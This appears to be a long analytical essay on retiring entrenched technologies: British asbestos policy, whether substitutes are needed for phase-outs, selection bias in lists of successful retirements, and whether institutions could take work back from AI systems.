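Owners often do not know where their asbestos is. In some prefabricated British schools, it covers steel frames behind wall panels. Even good records help only if people read them, and in a survey of 500 construction workers, a third said they had never checked the asbestos register before starting work on a new site.

The Work and Pensions Committee recommended a central register of asbestos in non-domestic buildings. The government replied that a register would duplicate records owners already have to keep. It also pointed out that people had consulted an earlier national register, of tower cranes, only four times while the rules requiring it were in force. But a builder about to drill into a ceiling has a much better reason to check a register for asbestos than most people have to look up a crane.

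Removal is also expensive. Most large jobs in Britain need a licensed contractor, who must notify the authorities at least 14 days in advance, monitor the air and arrange medical checks for workers (Mitchell, Sandhu and colleagues, 2022, *Second Post Implementation Review of the Control of Asbestos Regulations 2012*). The head of the British Occupational Hygiene Society called the arrangements for disposing of the waste "a postcode lottery".

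Owners can avoid most of this expense because the law lets them leave asbestos in place if it is in good condition and unlikely to be disturbed. They have to record it, check it and warn anyone who might disturb it. This policy works only while the material stays intact. The British Safety Council's *Asbestos essentials getting it right* reports that surveyors recorded some damage to 71% of 710,433 items of asbestos in British buildings. The damage may often be slight, but it is hard to call most of that material undisturbed.

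### The dispute over a removal deadline

In April 2022 the committee asked the government to set a 40-year deadline for removing asbestos from non-domestic buildings, starting with the most dangerous material and with places such as schools. France had a similar 40-year plan. Trade unions also wanted removal, arguing that managing asbestos in place was only ever a temporary measure and lets owners put off the cost.

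Julian Peto, an epidemiologist, warned the committee that mass removal could recreate the problem it was meant to solve. He cited experiments from the 1980s in which fibre levels rose enormously while workers removed asbestos from a building, and were still above their original level six months later, when people moved back in. A campaign group called his argument conjecture. John Cherrie, a professor of human health, told the committee that there was no evidence on whether removal should go faster or slower.

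The government rejected the deadline that July, in a reply published by the Work and Pensions Committee. The government expects asbestos to disappear eventually without one, because owners must remove the material before refurbishment or demolition. It believes a deadline would expose more removal workers to asbestos, disrupt schools and hospitals, and encourage careless work.

The stock model helps to show what the two sides need to measure. Suppose a building's asbestos exposes people to an amount $m$ in each year that it stays in place, and removing it exposes them to an amount $q$ once. On average the asbestos stays for $1/r$ years, so the total exposure per building is

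$$E = \frac{m}{r} + q$$

At a removal rate of 2.4% a year, a building waits about 42 years on average. Removing nine tenths of the asbestos within 40 years would require a rate of about 5.8% and cut the average wait to 17 years. That deadline would avoid roughly 25 years of in-place exposure per building, so it would reduce total exposure unless faster removal raised $q$ by more than $25m$.

The danger of removal is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears. The government also expects all the asbestos to come out, so workers will face some of that danger whenever it happens. The government's argument is stronger if a deadline would make removal dirtier or if waiting would make it safer. Waiting until demolition could be safer, for example, because nobody moves back into the building, whereas pupils return to a school that contractors have stripped. However, $m$ probably rises as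 materials age, which favours acting earlier.

Neither number is well known. HSE found no fibres in the air of seven schools in 2006, which suggests a low $m$, but seven schools are too few to represent the country. When it studied removal workers, some did not follow its guidance even though they knew researchers were watching. Mitchell and colleagues estimate that Britain's asbestos regulations will bring society a net benefit of £16.3 billion over 100 years. This estimate supports having the regulations but cannot settle the dispute, because HSE did not plan to include its research comparing removal with management in place.

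Stephen Timms, who chaired the committee, replied that exposure would probably rise anyway as owners renovated buildings to save energy, according to *Committee Publishes Government Response to Asbestos Management Report* by UKATA, a British asbestos training association. In June 2025 he answered a Commons debate on asbestos removal as minister, and a fellow Labour MP reminded him of his own proposal (Hansard, *Asbestos Removal*, 2025). HSE has also consulted on making post-removal checks more independent, which could lower $q$ without a deadline.

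The EU has concentrated on protecting the people who handle asbestos. A directive of November 2023 cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 0.1 to 0.01 fibres per millilitre. Poland's draft asbestos law is partly meant to apply the directive, according to the development ministry's assessment of the draft (Ministerstwo Rozwoju i Technologii, *Ocena skutków regulacji*, 2025). When the EU was considering the change, HSE objected that the underlying model assumed people would breathe air at the limit for their whole working lives, which few do. A stricter limit should make each removal safer, but it may also make removal more expensive and therefore slower.

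### Deaths from past exposure

Mesothelioma killed 2,146 people in Great Britain in 2024, compared with 2,255 in 2023 and an average of 2,508 a year from 2011 to 2020. Asbestos kills around 5,000 people a year there when deaths from lung cancer and asbestosis are included, according to UKATA's *HSE Latest Annual Work-related Fatalities* (2026). Over 70% of people who now die of mesothelioma are older than 75, and most of the deaths result from heavy asbestos use between 1950 and 1980. One study attributed about 46% of cases among men born in the 1940s to work in the building trades.

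Removing every remaining panel today would not prevent these deaths, because the fibres are already in people's lungs. The deaths are also weak evidence of how well management in place is working, since an electrician who drills into an old ceiling in 2026 would typically not fall ill until 2056 or later. Studies of fibres in lungs are better evidence, and they suggest that exposure fell rapidly in the 1970s and probably kept falling in the 1980s. HSE therefore expects deaths to decline through the 2020s and 2030s. Its projections beyond 2040 depend on assumptions about how much asbestos people have breathed in since the late 1990s.

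## Does a substitute decide whether a technology can be retired?

When Britain banned white asbestos in 1999, builders could buy other materials for insulation and roofing. Many people conclude from cases like this that a government cannot retire a technology until a substitute exists. President Emmanuel Macron took this position in 2017, when he promised that France would ban the weedkiller glyphosate "as soon as alternatives have been found" (quoted by Frédéric Goulet in a chapter of the book edited by Koretsky and Stegmaier).

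The general thesis is that societies retire an entrenched technology only when a substitute performs its function at a tolerable cost. This is weaker than Rogers's claim that technologies mostly disappear when better ones come along, so it is harder to refute.

### Making the thesis testable

People always do something else after a technology is retired, and a defender of the thesis could call that the substitute. If bankers had replaced their Concorde trips with telephone calls, the telephone would count. To avoid this circularity, we have to ask which alternatives were available on the date of the decision and what people then expected them to cost.

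The word "tolerable" causes a similar problem, because people evidently tolerated any retirement that lasted. An estimate made before the decision provides a more independent standard. By the EPA's 1985 forecast, replacing the lead in petrol would have been worthwhile even at three times the expected cost.

We also have to define a technology's function before judging whether it had a substitute. Any long-range airliner could replace Concorde if Concorde's function was to cross the Atlantic, but none could if its function was to cross in under three and a half hours. It seems fairest to define the function by what users paid extra for, which in this case was speed.

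People who lose a technology can be in one of four situations. Drivers who gave up leaded petrol had a substitute that worked about as well and cost about the same. Refrigerator makers in 1987 faced substitutes that were worse or more expensive. Dutch voters could fall back on paper ballots. Concorde's passengers had to do without the speed. A fallback can be as good as the newer method or much worse, but people at least know that it works. For AI, the fallback would usually be human labour.

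The table compares the six cases, which all come from sceptics' lists of successful retreats. For every case except CFCs, the years run from the first binding step to the end of normal or new use.

| Case | Function | Substitute at decision | Cost to users | Who decided | Years taken | What remained | Re-entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol (US) | Preventing engine knock | Equal: unleaded petrol | Under 2 cents a gallon | Environmental regulator | 22 | Leaded fuel for small aircraft | None on roads |
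| CFCs | Cooling, foams, sprays, cleaning | Ready for some uses, untested for others | Early estimates of 2–5 times the price of CFCs | Governments, by treaty | 10 for a cut of over 80% | Gas in old foam and in the air | Illegal production in China |
| Nuclear power (Germany) | Electricity | Equal for users: mainly coal, gas and imports | Wholesale prices up 3.9% | Government | 12 | Radioactive waste | None in Germany, under way in Taiwan |
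| Concorde | Fast Atlantic crossing | None as fast | About 3.5 hours a trip | Two airlines and Airbus | Under 1 | Museum aircraft | None, but new designs exist |
| Electronic voting (Netherlands) | Recording and counting votes | Fallback: paper | Slower counts, more staff | Court, ministers, parliament | Under 2 | No machines in use | Lower house refused a trial in 2016 |
| Asbestos (Britain) | Fireproofing, insulation, reinforcement | Other building materials | Expensive removal from old buildings | Government | 14 | Asbestos in about 310,000 non-domestic premises | None |

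Voting machines and Concorde were the only two of the six technologies retired in less than two years. They were the only two for which nobody had to build a substitute, because paper ballots and subsonic flights were already in use. But they were also the least entrenched of the six, which may explain the speed just as well.

### Is a substitute enough?

Midgley drove on an ethanol blend in 1921, 53 years before the EPA's first rules on unleaded petrol. Ethanol was scarce and more expensive than lead, so a defender of the thesis could say that drivers had no tolerable substitute for much of that time. Asbestos is a clearer case, because builders in many places still use it even though those in Europe and Canada manage without it.

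A simple comparison helps to explain how a usable substitute can go unused. Let $c$ be the extra cost to users of switching to the substitute, and $h$ the harm to other people that switching avoids. Users have a financial reason to switch on their own only if $c$ is negative. Society as a whole gains if $c$ is less than $h$. A harmful technology can therefore survive alongside a good substitute if

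$$0 < c < h$$

Leaded petrol was in this range in the mid-1980s. Without a substitute, users lose the whole value of the function, $v$, and retirement is worthwhile only if $h$ exceeds $v$. For an entrenched technology, $v$ is usually very large. A substitute can therefore greatly reduce what users lose by retiring a technology and still give them no reason to start retiring it.

Users can also adopt the substitute and keep the old technology. Goulet studied this in Argentina and Brazil, where governments have promoted biological pest control as an alternative to chemical pesticides. Farmers release insects that attack pests, for instance, or spray bacteria and fungi. These methods are older than most synthetic pesticides. They act more slowly, kill fewer pests and depend on the local climate, so they are probably a worse option for a large farm, though some fruit growers in Patagonia use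 them because their export markets demand low pesticide residues.

Argentina began its policy in 2013 and Brazil in 2019. Both put biological pest control in a broader category, "bioinputs", which also includes bacteria that help soya plants take up nitrogen. Soya is an export crop grown with large amounts of pesticide, and its growers already relied on these bacteria, so the policies grouped the alternative to pesticides with a product they used. The officials Goulet interviewed wanted biological and chemical methods to complement each other. One of them, the head of Argentina's biotechnology division, worried that presenting chemicals as a disaster would make enemies for the biological products.

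The industry changed in the same direction. Brazil's small producers of biological controls formed their own association in 2007. In the 2010s large pesticide companies bought some of these producers and joined the association, whose executive secretary told Goulet in 2018 that "one technology is not going to replace the other". In 2019 a new body, CropLife Brasil, brought together the makers of pesticides, biological controls, seeds and biotechnology.

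European lamp manufacturers also sold both the old product and its substitute, but were willing to accept a phase-out. The difference may be that the EU stopped sales of the old bulbs, while Argentina and Brazil promoted the alternative without planning a break from pesticides. A company that sells both products has less to lose from a ban, but without a ban it can go on selling both. Goulet's interviews are good evidence of what officials and companies intended, but not of whether farmers would have used more or less pesticide without the biological products.

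Diesel cars suggest that having a substitute is not enough for a technology to be retired. Drivers could always buy petrol cars instead, and in the early 1990s about 10% of cars were diesels in both Europe and Japan. Yet Japan phased diesels out within a few years, while Europe encouraged people to buy more. In *Technology discontinuation as a continuous process*, Sardo and Pfotenhauer traced the European decisions through interviews in 2019 and 2020 and more than 200 documents.

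With diesel cars, the goal of cleaner city air conflicted with the goal of lower carbon dioxide emissions. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides and fine particles that harm people nearby, so a petrol car was a good substitute for anyone worried about city air. But diesels use less fuel per kilometre, and European regulators in the 1990s wanted to cut carbon dioxide. They made a voluntary agreement with carmakers that set a target for average emissions and let each company choose how to meet it. The companies already had diesel engines, and governments taxed diesel lightly. Carmakers still missed their targets repeatedly, and the EU made limits compulsory in 2009.

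Whether a technology counts as a substitute can depend on which harm people want to avoid. Diesel was a partial substitute for less efficient petrol engines, and Sardo and Pfotenhauer argue that it let carmakers and governments put off larger changes, such as hybrids or less driving. They cite similar research finding that bans on DDT made other pesticides seem more legitimate. Their method is suited to studying how people justified keeping diesel, but it cannot measure how much sooner Europe would have changed otherwise. Japan is also an imperfect comparison because it had committed to hybrid cars earlier.

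The makers of an old technology may improve it in response to competition, which historians of technology call the sailing-ship effect. Some lamp manufacturers introduced halogen bulbs, which were also incandescent but were 40% more efficient and lasted twice as long. According to Bento and colleagues, the new bulbs slowed the switch to other kinds of lighting but didn't prevent it.

### Is a substitute necessary?

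Concorde does not refute the thesis, because the thesis covers only entrenched technologies and few people depended on Concorde. It would refute a thesis that covered every technology. None of the six cases involves an entrenched technology that many users gave up and then did without. This is some support for the thesis, although six cases are very few and they are not a random sample.

The uses that governments exempted are better evidence. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries gave up CFC sprays early but kept CFC asthma inhalers for years. The American asbestos rule stopped imports within months but gave chlorine plants years to adapt. In each case the same officials applied the same law to the same substance, and they allowed more time where users had no substitute ready. For small aircraft, Congress went further and protected the supply of leaded fuel.

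The comparison is imperfect. Inhalers are more important to their users than hairspray is, and chlorine companies may have lobbied harder than other asbestos users. Small quantities are also easier to exempt. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if substitutes mattered little.

CFCs refute the strict version of the thesis, which requires a substitute on the date of the decision. Governments agreed to restrict them before anyone had tested replacements for some important uses. CFCs are consistent with a weaker version, which requires a substitute only by the date the restriction takes effect. Under that version, governments need good reason to expect a substitute when they make the decision, as they had with CFCs.

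A deadline can also help to produce the substitute. Lütkehaus and Hoppmann (2024), in *Dead End Ahead*, studied how carmakers responded to an EU rule adopted in 2023, which required new cars to emit no carbon dioxide from 2035. They conducted 27 interviews, with managers from nine large carmakers as well as employee representatives, consultants, trade unionists and other experts. The rule affected the companies in four ways:

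- **Attention.** Managers stopped arguing about whether to change and began to discuss how. In one company with headquarters outside Europe, forecasts had failed to persuade people, but the regulation did.
- **Exclusion.** Companies had less reason to invest in combustion engines, and could expect their competitors to make the same choice.
- **Forecasting.** A car model typically sells for six to eight years, so a company that wanted a full run before 2035 had to launch its last new combustion model between about 2027 and 2029.
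- **Coordination.** Suppliers, investors and builders of charging stations could plan for the same date.

Coordination matters because an electric car is a poor substitute without charging stations. A common deadline also helps with the problem in the lock-in model, where nobody wants to switch alone.

The rule did not name battery cars as the replacement, but it favoured them because they were more mature than hydrogen cars or synthetic fuels. A ban with an early date may therefore lock in whichever substitute is most mature, even if another would later have proved better. This risk is larger when the substitute needs its own infrastructure.

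Companies also had to believe the deadline. Those that doubted it kept production lines and car designs that could handle both kinds of engine, and one manager compared the extra cost to an insurance premium. If enough companies hedge this way, the substitute will develop more slowly, and politicians can postpone the ban more easily. Some German politicians were already discussing whether to lift it when Sardo and Pfotenhauer wrote their study. Carmakers also kept combustion engines for other markets, and one expected to sell a substantial number until 2050.

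Lütkehaus and Hoppmann conclude that phase-out rules are highly effective. Their interviews support a somewhat weaker claim, because the managers were describing plans for a ban more than a decade away. Most of the companies were also investing in electric cars before the EU acted, and one manager said the rule had reinforced the company's strategy without changing it. The study is better evidence that a ban can speed up the move to an existing substitute than that a ban can create one.

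When Germany phased out nuclear power, the substitutes were good enough for electricity users, and most of the cost fell on people who breathed dirtier air and hardly noticed it. A cost is most likely to stop a retirement if it falls on people who notice it and can organise against it.

### What a retirement needs besides a substitute

Bento and colleagues screened 1,094 search results for relevance, then looked for the causes of decline in 66 articles on incandescent bulbs, heating oil, nuclear power and combustion-engine cars. Competition from substitutes appeared in all four cases, but government bans and the end of subsidies also reduced demand. Loss of public legitimacy tended to come earlier. All four technologies were already declining somewhere, so we cannot tell from the review whether the same pressures also exist where technologies survive.

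Unlike leaded petrol, heating oil declined in American homes without a national ban. Its use fell sharply from the late 1970s, levelled off, and fell again after the late 2000s, when fracking made natural gas cheap. In the Northeast, the share of homes heated with oil dropped from 29% to 23% between 2009 and 2015. Banks also offered better terms for gas equipment, and local groups campaigned against the pollution from oil, but the timing suggests that price mattered a great deal. In the comparison above, $c$ had become negative for many households, so they gained by switching.

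When the substitute costs users more, someone with authority has to make them switch. Leaded petrol began to disappear in the US only after the EPA made filling stations sell unleaded. Something similar may be true of electric cars, which made up 93% of new car sales in Norway in 2023 but only 18% worldwide, although carmakers sell them in many countries. Government incentives are a likely reason for the difference, though Norwegians are also richer than most people.

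Authorities also need a reason to act. The hole in the ozone layer and the accident at Fukushima were easy to see, whereas asbestos deaths came decades after exposure. But visible harm is not strictly necessary. The German judges ruled against voting machines without evidence that any had miscounted, and Concorde's operators were losing money. These cases share a reason that the people in charge could not easily ignore.

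A decision to retire a technology is easier to carry out when few companies produce it. Governments could restrict the companies that made CFCs without inspecting every refrigerator, and the Dutch ministry had to deal with only two main makers of voting machines. But having few producers does little to bring about the decision, since a small number of companies also supplied lead additives during the decades when nobody stopped them.

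Of these conditions, a tolerable substitute matters most for which uses of an entrenched technology can end, because governments repeatedly made exceptions where users had none, but it matters much less for when they end. Unless the substitute is cheaper for users, the timing depends on a body that can order the change and has a strong reason to do so. Having few producers then makes it easier to stop new production, but not to remove what is already installed, such as the asbestos in British buildings.

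## How the choice of cases biases the evidence

Leaded petrol, CFCs and the other technologies compared so far all come from lists of technologies that were successfully retired. This causes selection bias, the error that arises when cases are chosen by their outcome. Such lists leave out failed attempts, so we cannot use them to estimate how often attempts succeed. We also cannot tell whether the conditions that the successes share, such as a tolerable substitute, caused them to succeed, because the failures may have had those conditions too.

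### What a list of successes can prove

Suppose that 200 entrenched technologies have faced serious attempts at removal. (Nobody knows the real number.) In one possible history 20 of these attempts succeeded, and in another 150 did. A writer who wants to show that retirement is possible picks eight famous successes. Both histories contain more than eight, so the writer could produce the same list whether the success rate was 10% or 75%. If $k$ is the number of successes, the probability that the writer can fill the list is

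$$P(\text{list} \mid k=20) = P(\text{list} \mid k=150) = 1$$

and the list gives us no reason to prefer one history to the other.

It would be different if somebody had drawn eight of the 200 attempts by lot and all eight had turned out to be successes. With 150 successes, the probability of that is

$$\frac{150}{200}\cdot\frac{149}{199}\cdots\frac{143}{193} \approx 0.095$$

With 20 successes it is about two in a billion. The same eight names would then be overwhelming evidence for the higher rate.

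A hand-picked list shows only that at least eight of the 200 attempts (4%) succeeded. This refutes the claim that societies never retire entrenched technologies, but is consistent with their doing so rarely.

A sceptic could reply, with some justification, that famous successes would be hard to find if success were rare. If only eight successes ever became famous, they would make up 40% of all successes in the first history and about 5% in the second. Anyone who knew which share was realistic could estimate $k$ from the length of the list, but nobody seems to have measured how often a retirement becomes famous.

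Selection can also mislead us about causes. Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, describes scholars who studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had grown fast while their governments kept tight control of labour, and the scholars concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries on labour repression, from 1 (unions were free) to 4 (unions were illegal, under full government control or facing severe violence), and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression explained only 7% of the variation in growth, and countries that repressed labour more grew slightly more slowly.

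Choosing cases by region had a similar effect. Among East Asian countries, repression appeared to explain 56% of the variation in growth, but growth there was unusually high, so choosing the region was close to choosing cases by their outcome. Geddes does not claim to have disproved the hypothesis, since her test leaves out other influences on growth. But when she retested three well-known studies on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, her conclusion differed from the original study's each time.

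Looking only at successful retirements could also mislead us about substitutes. If 90% of successful retirements had a tolerable substitute, but 90% of failed attempts did too, the figure wouldn't show that substitutes make retirement more likely to succeed. The exemptions for asthma inhalers and chlorine plants avoid this problem because they let us compare uses that ended with uses that continued.

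### Entries that should not count

Sceptics' lists include human cloning, London's electric taxis, Concorde, asbestos and leaded petrol. The first three are not retirements of entrenched technologies. Asbestos was entrenched but is still in many buildings. Of the five, only leaded petrol was entrenched and has also disappeared from its main use.

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines why organisations give up on AI systems. It distinguishes non-development, a decision not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, a decision to stop building or using one. That distinction would exclude cloning from a list of retired technologies, at least where nobody tried it. But abandonment still includes projects that an organisation cancelled before anyone used them, so a study of entrenched technologies needs a narrower category.

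Lists also go out of date when governments change their minds. Germany, Italy and Taiwan all closed their last reactors, while Belgium, Sweden and South Korea stopped short of a full phase-out. Counting closures gives three successes in six attempts, but only Germany's remains if we exclude phase-outs that a government has since moved to reverse. These are six well-known cases, so neither count is a success rate. A 2023 list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, still lists Italy's rejection of nuclear power as lasting from 1987 "to present".

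A policy announcement can also be mistaken for a retirement. In *Phase-out*, Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues reviewed 870 academic publications and found more than 120 targets for phase-outs. For some of these, such as kerosene in air transport, researchers had proposed a phase-out but no government had adopted a policy to carry it out. Governments that do adopt a policy may still retreat from it. In *Energy technology phase-out*, Kerr and Winskel (2021) describe plans to replace analogue energy meters with smart meters. Some governments made the change compulsory, then relaxed the rules or made it voluntary after the public objected.

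Counting each technology once can also hide attempts that failed before one succeeded. Leaded petrol and CFCs would count as two successes, but local bans on leaded petrol in the 1920s and the EPA's 1980 proposal to freeze CFC use both failed. Counting attempts would add at least two failures, although leaded petrol was hardly entrenched at the time of the first bans.

The Montreal Protocol is probably an exceptional case too. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies, 82 of them good enough for a combined statistical analysis, and found that only treaties on trade and finance were consistently effective. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions may partly explain why it worked. Someone who knew only that protocol would expect too much from the next treaty.

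### Abandonments that people forget

The bias can also make retiring a technology look harder than it is. Suppose 150 of the 200 attempts succeeded, but people remember only eight of those successes. The 50 failures are easy to find because the technologies are still around. Anyone counting from memory would find eight successes in 58 attempts, or 14%, when the true rate is 75%.

Maas makes a related argument about technologies that nobody built. He points out on Verfassungsblog that people remember new weapons and failed arms control, but tend to forget weapons that governments decided against. Even when historians know about such a decision, they may assume the technology would never have worked. Maas accepts that this was sometimes the reason, but in other cases governments held back because of treaty commitments, public pressure or quarrels between officials. He therefore thinks his own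 survey may undercount cases of restraint.

Organisations also have little reason to publicise projects they have dropped. Chappidi and Singh note that an earlier study of 40 public cases of AI abandonment looked mainly at systems dropped after deployment because of real or potential harm. They combined an incident database with a survey of practitioners, which can reach projects that never made the news. They found that organisations often abandon AI systems for reasons largely unrelated to ethics. Their list of possible reasons includes poor data, high costs and weak support from management. If we relied on public scandals alone, we would probably overestimate how often protest ends a project and underestimate how often cost does.

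Survivorship bias, which comes from looking only at what has lasted, also affects which technologies people call entrenched. If a technology counts as entrenched only when nobody has managed to remove it, then no entrenched technology can ever be retired. A fair test has to judge entrenchment by what people could have known before the outcome. In early 2006, for example, an observer could reasonably have called the Dutch voting machines entrenched. They now look easy to retire because the country went back to paper so quickly. They may really have been, since people could still vote on paper, but an observer in 2006 could have known that too.

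### Collections of restraint

AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger tried to study the question more carefully by investigating three technologies that seemed very valuable but that people avoided or adopted slowly. They were nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere), and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

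AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. It also suggests that challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, could have brought forward Covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. It attributes the restraint largely to social norms, especially where regulators can enforce them. A drug company that ran such trials in defiance of medical ethics could be fined and lose its standing among doctors.

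However, AI Impacts calls uncertainty about who could have captured the value "the biggest reason for doubt" about its conclusion. Cheaper cooling or an earlier vaccine would benefit the whole world, but no company could have charged the world for it. If a technology is worth $V$ to society, a company can keep a share $s$, and it expects to lose $p$ by breaking the norm, it will hold back when

$$sV < p$$

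A company that could keep only 0.1% of a technology's trillion-dollar value has a $1 billion incentive to pursue it. AI Impacts therefore cannot tell whether the incentive in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. It expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, so its cases may make restraint look easier than it would be for AI.

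The estimates of value are also uncertain because nobody has used geoengineering on a large scale. It has not been shown to be safe, partly because the opponents who make this point stopped the experiments. The taboo on research was less durable than the restraint on use. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years.

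The AI Impacts project looks for cases of restraint by brainstorming, asking people for examples and searching earlier writing, so it selects cases by their outcome too. That is reasonable for learning how restraint can work, but to learn when it works, AI Impacts would also need cases in which someone gave in to a similar temptation. Its longer list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, adds candidates that AI Impacts has not investigated, including airships, recreational drugs and the genetic engineering of humans. The list also includes CFCs, although industry pursued them for half a century before giving them up.

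Heninger expects that society would muddle along during a long halt to AI, with regulation stifling one industry while the others carry on. He disagrees with people who argue that a halt would require a global police state or that society would decline without AI. The US started almost no new nuclear power stations for decades after 1978, but its economy kept growing and its government did not become a dictatorship. His cases are good evidence that stopping a technology need not end in disaster, but weaker evidence of how often a society can stop one, and he accepts that most technologies never face a ban. Most of his examples of long pauses lasted about 50 years, so they are weak evidence about much longer ones. He also thinks that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can stop an existing technology from spreading. If he is right, even a high success rate in his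 cases would not carry over to technologies that people already use.

Maas has a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need further analysis. One is the early electric car, whose decline he attributes to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. But weak batteries seem at least as likely an explanation. If so, buyers were mostly choosing the better product.

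His most useful example for estimating a rate is nuclear weapons, because he gives a total as well as a number of successes. He writes on Verfassungsblog that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, which implies that 71% to 76% of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. The rate would be lower if we left out programmes that governments only considered. It also measures how often countries stop before or soon after acquiring a weapon, which is probably easier than giving up something their industry and laws already depend on.

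### Comparing whole sets of cases

Kerr and Winskel (2022), in *Have we been here before?*, warn that arguments from historical analogy tend to be "partial and anecdotal" and can mislead. To learn how Britain could phase out fossil-fuel heating, they reviewed phase-outs of five types of energy technology in twenty countries. Unlike the sceptics' lists, their evidence includes phase-outs that governments delayed or abandoned.

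Supporters of hydrogen heating often cite Britain's switch from town gas to natural gas in the 1960s and 1970s, because engineers converted millions of household appliances and hydrogen would require similar work. But as Kerr and Winskel point out, natural gas was abundant, less toxic than town gas and gave users better heating. Hydrogen would lower carbon emissions without heating homes any better, so households would have less reason to accept the disruption. Central control also made the earlier switch easier, whereas a hydrogen conversion would need many public and private organisations to cooperate.

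Kerr and Winskel admit that their choice of cases was inevitably selective. For the 2021 report that preceded the article, they read the summaries of the first 50 articles from each search and consulted policy advisers, and they arrived at some of the most frequently cited analogies. Trencher and colleagues found a similar preference for well-known targets across research on phase-outs. A systematic search can therefore reproduce the bias in the existing literature.

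Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, avoided this problem by using statistics that exist for every country, whether or not anyone has written about its phase-outs. They looked at coal, oil and gas used to generate electricity between 1960 and 2018, in 105 countries that each produced more than 10 TWh of electricity a year, as well as in world regions. They measured each decline over ten years as a share of the whole electricity supply:

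$$d = \frac{F_{0} - F_{10}}{\tfrac{1}{2}(E_{0} + E_{10})}$$

Here $F$ is the electricity from the declining fuel and $E$ is the total electricity supply, at the start and end of the decade. Coal power in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by a third between 2008 and 2018, but this counts as 11% because coal provided only part of that supply.

Of the 245 declines found, 147 exceeded 5% of supply, including some that governments had pledged but not yet carried out. Of these 147, 43 were in larger systems, which supplied over 100 TWh a year. The fastest declines were nearly all in small countries.

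| Electricity system | Fastest declines over ten years |
|---|---|
| Under 50 TWh a year | 10 of the 11 declines above 30% |
| 100 to 1,000 TWh | Nearly all below 25%, except UK coal (30%) |
| Single countries over 1,000 TWh | Rarely above 10%, except US coal (19%) |
| OECD as a group | Coal (11%) |
| World | Oil (5%) |

Ten of the 11 fastest declines happened in small countries, so a writer who listed only those 11 might wrongly expect large countries to move as quickly. Chance could explain part of the pattern, because there are more small electricity systems and so more opportunities for an extreme result. Vinichenko and colleagues tested for this and concluded that size itself matters, probably because large systems contain more kinds of power station and more political interests. Fast declines were also less common where demand for electricity was growing quickly.

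The sample also somewhat supports the view that substitutes matter. In nearly all the large declines, nuclear power, renewables or another fuel replaced most of what was lost. Falling demand was the main cause only after the Soviet Union collapsed and many factories closed. This is better evidence than six hand-picked retirements, though it covers only electricity, which people can hardly do without.

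Many of these declines did not last. Fuel use often grew before or after the ten-year period, so declines over twenty years were generally no faster. No primary energy source has declined worldwide since the industrial revolution began. A country can give up a fuel while the world burns more of it, so a count of national successes can look much better than the global record.

Even from this sample, we can't estimate how often attempts succeed, because it includes declines that no government had planned and leaves out governments that tried to reduce coal use and failed. Most of the declines also fell well short of a full retirement. The study does show how fast past declines were, which helps in judging whether a planned phase-out is realistic. For example, half of the scenarios it examined for limiting global warming to 1.5°C require coal in Asia to decline faster than any fuel did in the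 43 larger cases.

### A rule for choosing cases

The choice of method matters a good deal. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used computer simulations to compare rules for choosing cases, and found that some are much more reliable than others for identifying causes. For retired technologies, a reasonable rule would be:

1. Pick a starting date and define entrenchment using only facts that people could have known then. For example, include a technology if most of the organisations or households that perform its function use it, and if replacing it would take them more than a year.
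2. List every serious attempt to retire these technologies after that date. An attempt could count as serious once a legislature, regulator, court or operator had taken a formal step towards ending normal use. Repeated attempts on the same technology should count separately.
3. Check each attempt after the same length of time, such as 10 and 25 years. Record whether new use ended, how much of the installed stock remained, and whether users kept the function.
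4. Keep the failures in the sample, and record any re-entry.

Under the first step, leaded petrol would qualify in 1970 but not in 1924. Concorde would never qualify, because most people who crossed the Atlantic flew on other aircraft. Dutch voting machines would be a borderline case in 2006, because they were used almost everywhere but were quick to replace. The researcher would have to decide whether to include them before knowing whether they were later retired.

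The third step is to keep different outcomes separate. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, warns that arguments about this bias can get stuck on disagreements about which outcome is being studied. Asbestos in Britain, for example, would count as a success if the outcome is ending new use, but as unfinished if it is removing the asbestos already in place. Unless these outcomes are kept separate, two researchers could look at the same facts and disagree about the success rate.

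Some bias would remain, because people are more likely to try to retire a technology when they think they will succeed. If 1,000 technologies are entrenched and people try to retire 200 of them and succeed with 150, then 75% of attempts succeed but only 15% of the entrenched technologies are retired. Neither number gives the chance of retiring a technology that nobody has tried to retire. Many of the other 800 may be harmless, so nobody has a reason to retire them, but some may have survived because removing them looked hopeless.

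Following the rule would require only a random sample of attempts from the list, not a complete history of technology. A sample of 20 would contain about two successes if the true success rate were 10%, and about 15 if it were 75%.

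## Could people take functions back from AI?

AI has not been in wide use long enough for anyone to measure how often societies succeed in retiring it once it is entrenched. But most of the earlier retirements had a tolerable substitute, and at first AI usually has one too, in the human labour it displaced. A bank that gives its loan applications to an AI system in January can give them back to its loan officers in March.

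Human skill, the substitute for AI, declines without use. Unleaded petrol did not get worse while drivers bought leaded, and the Dutch could return to paper ballots partly because counting votes takes little training. Loan officers, however, need practice to maintain their judgement, and those who retire may be hard to replace if, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, people stop training for the job.

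### What an office would need

A welfare office that wants to take claim decisions back from an AI system, for example, needs enough people who can still decide claims to handle all of them. It also needs written procedures, which can be kept on file but go out of date when the law or the software changes. Finally, it needs people who can tell a good decision from a bad one.

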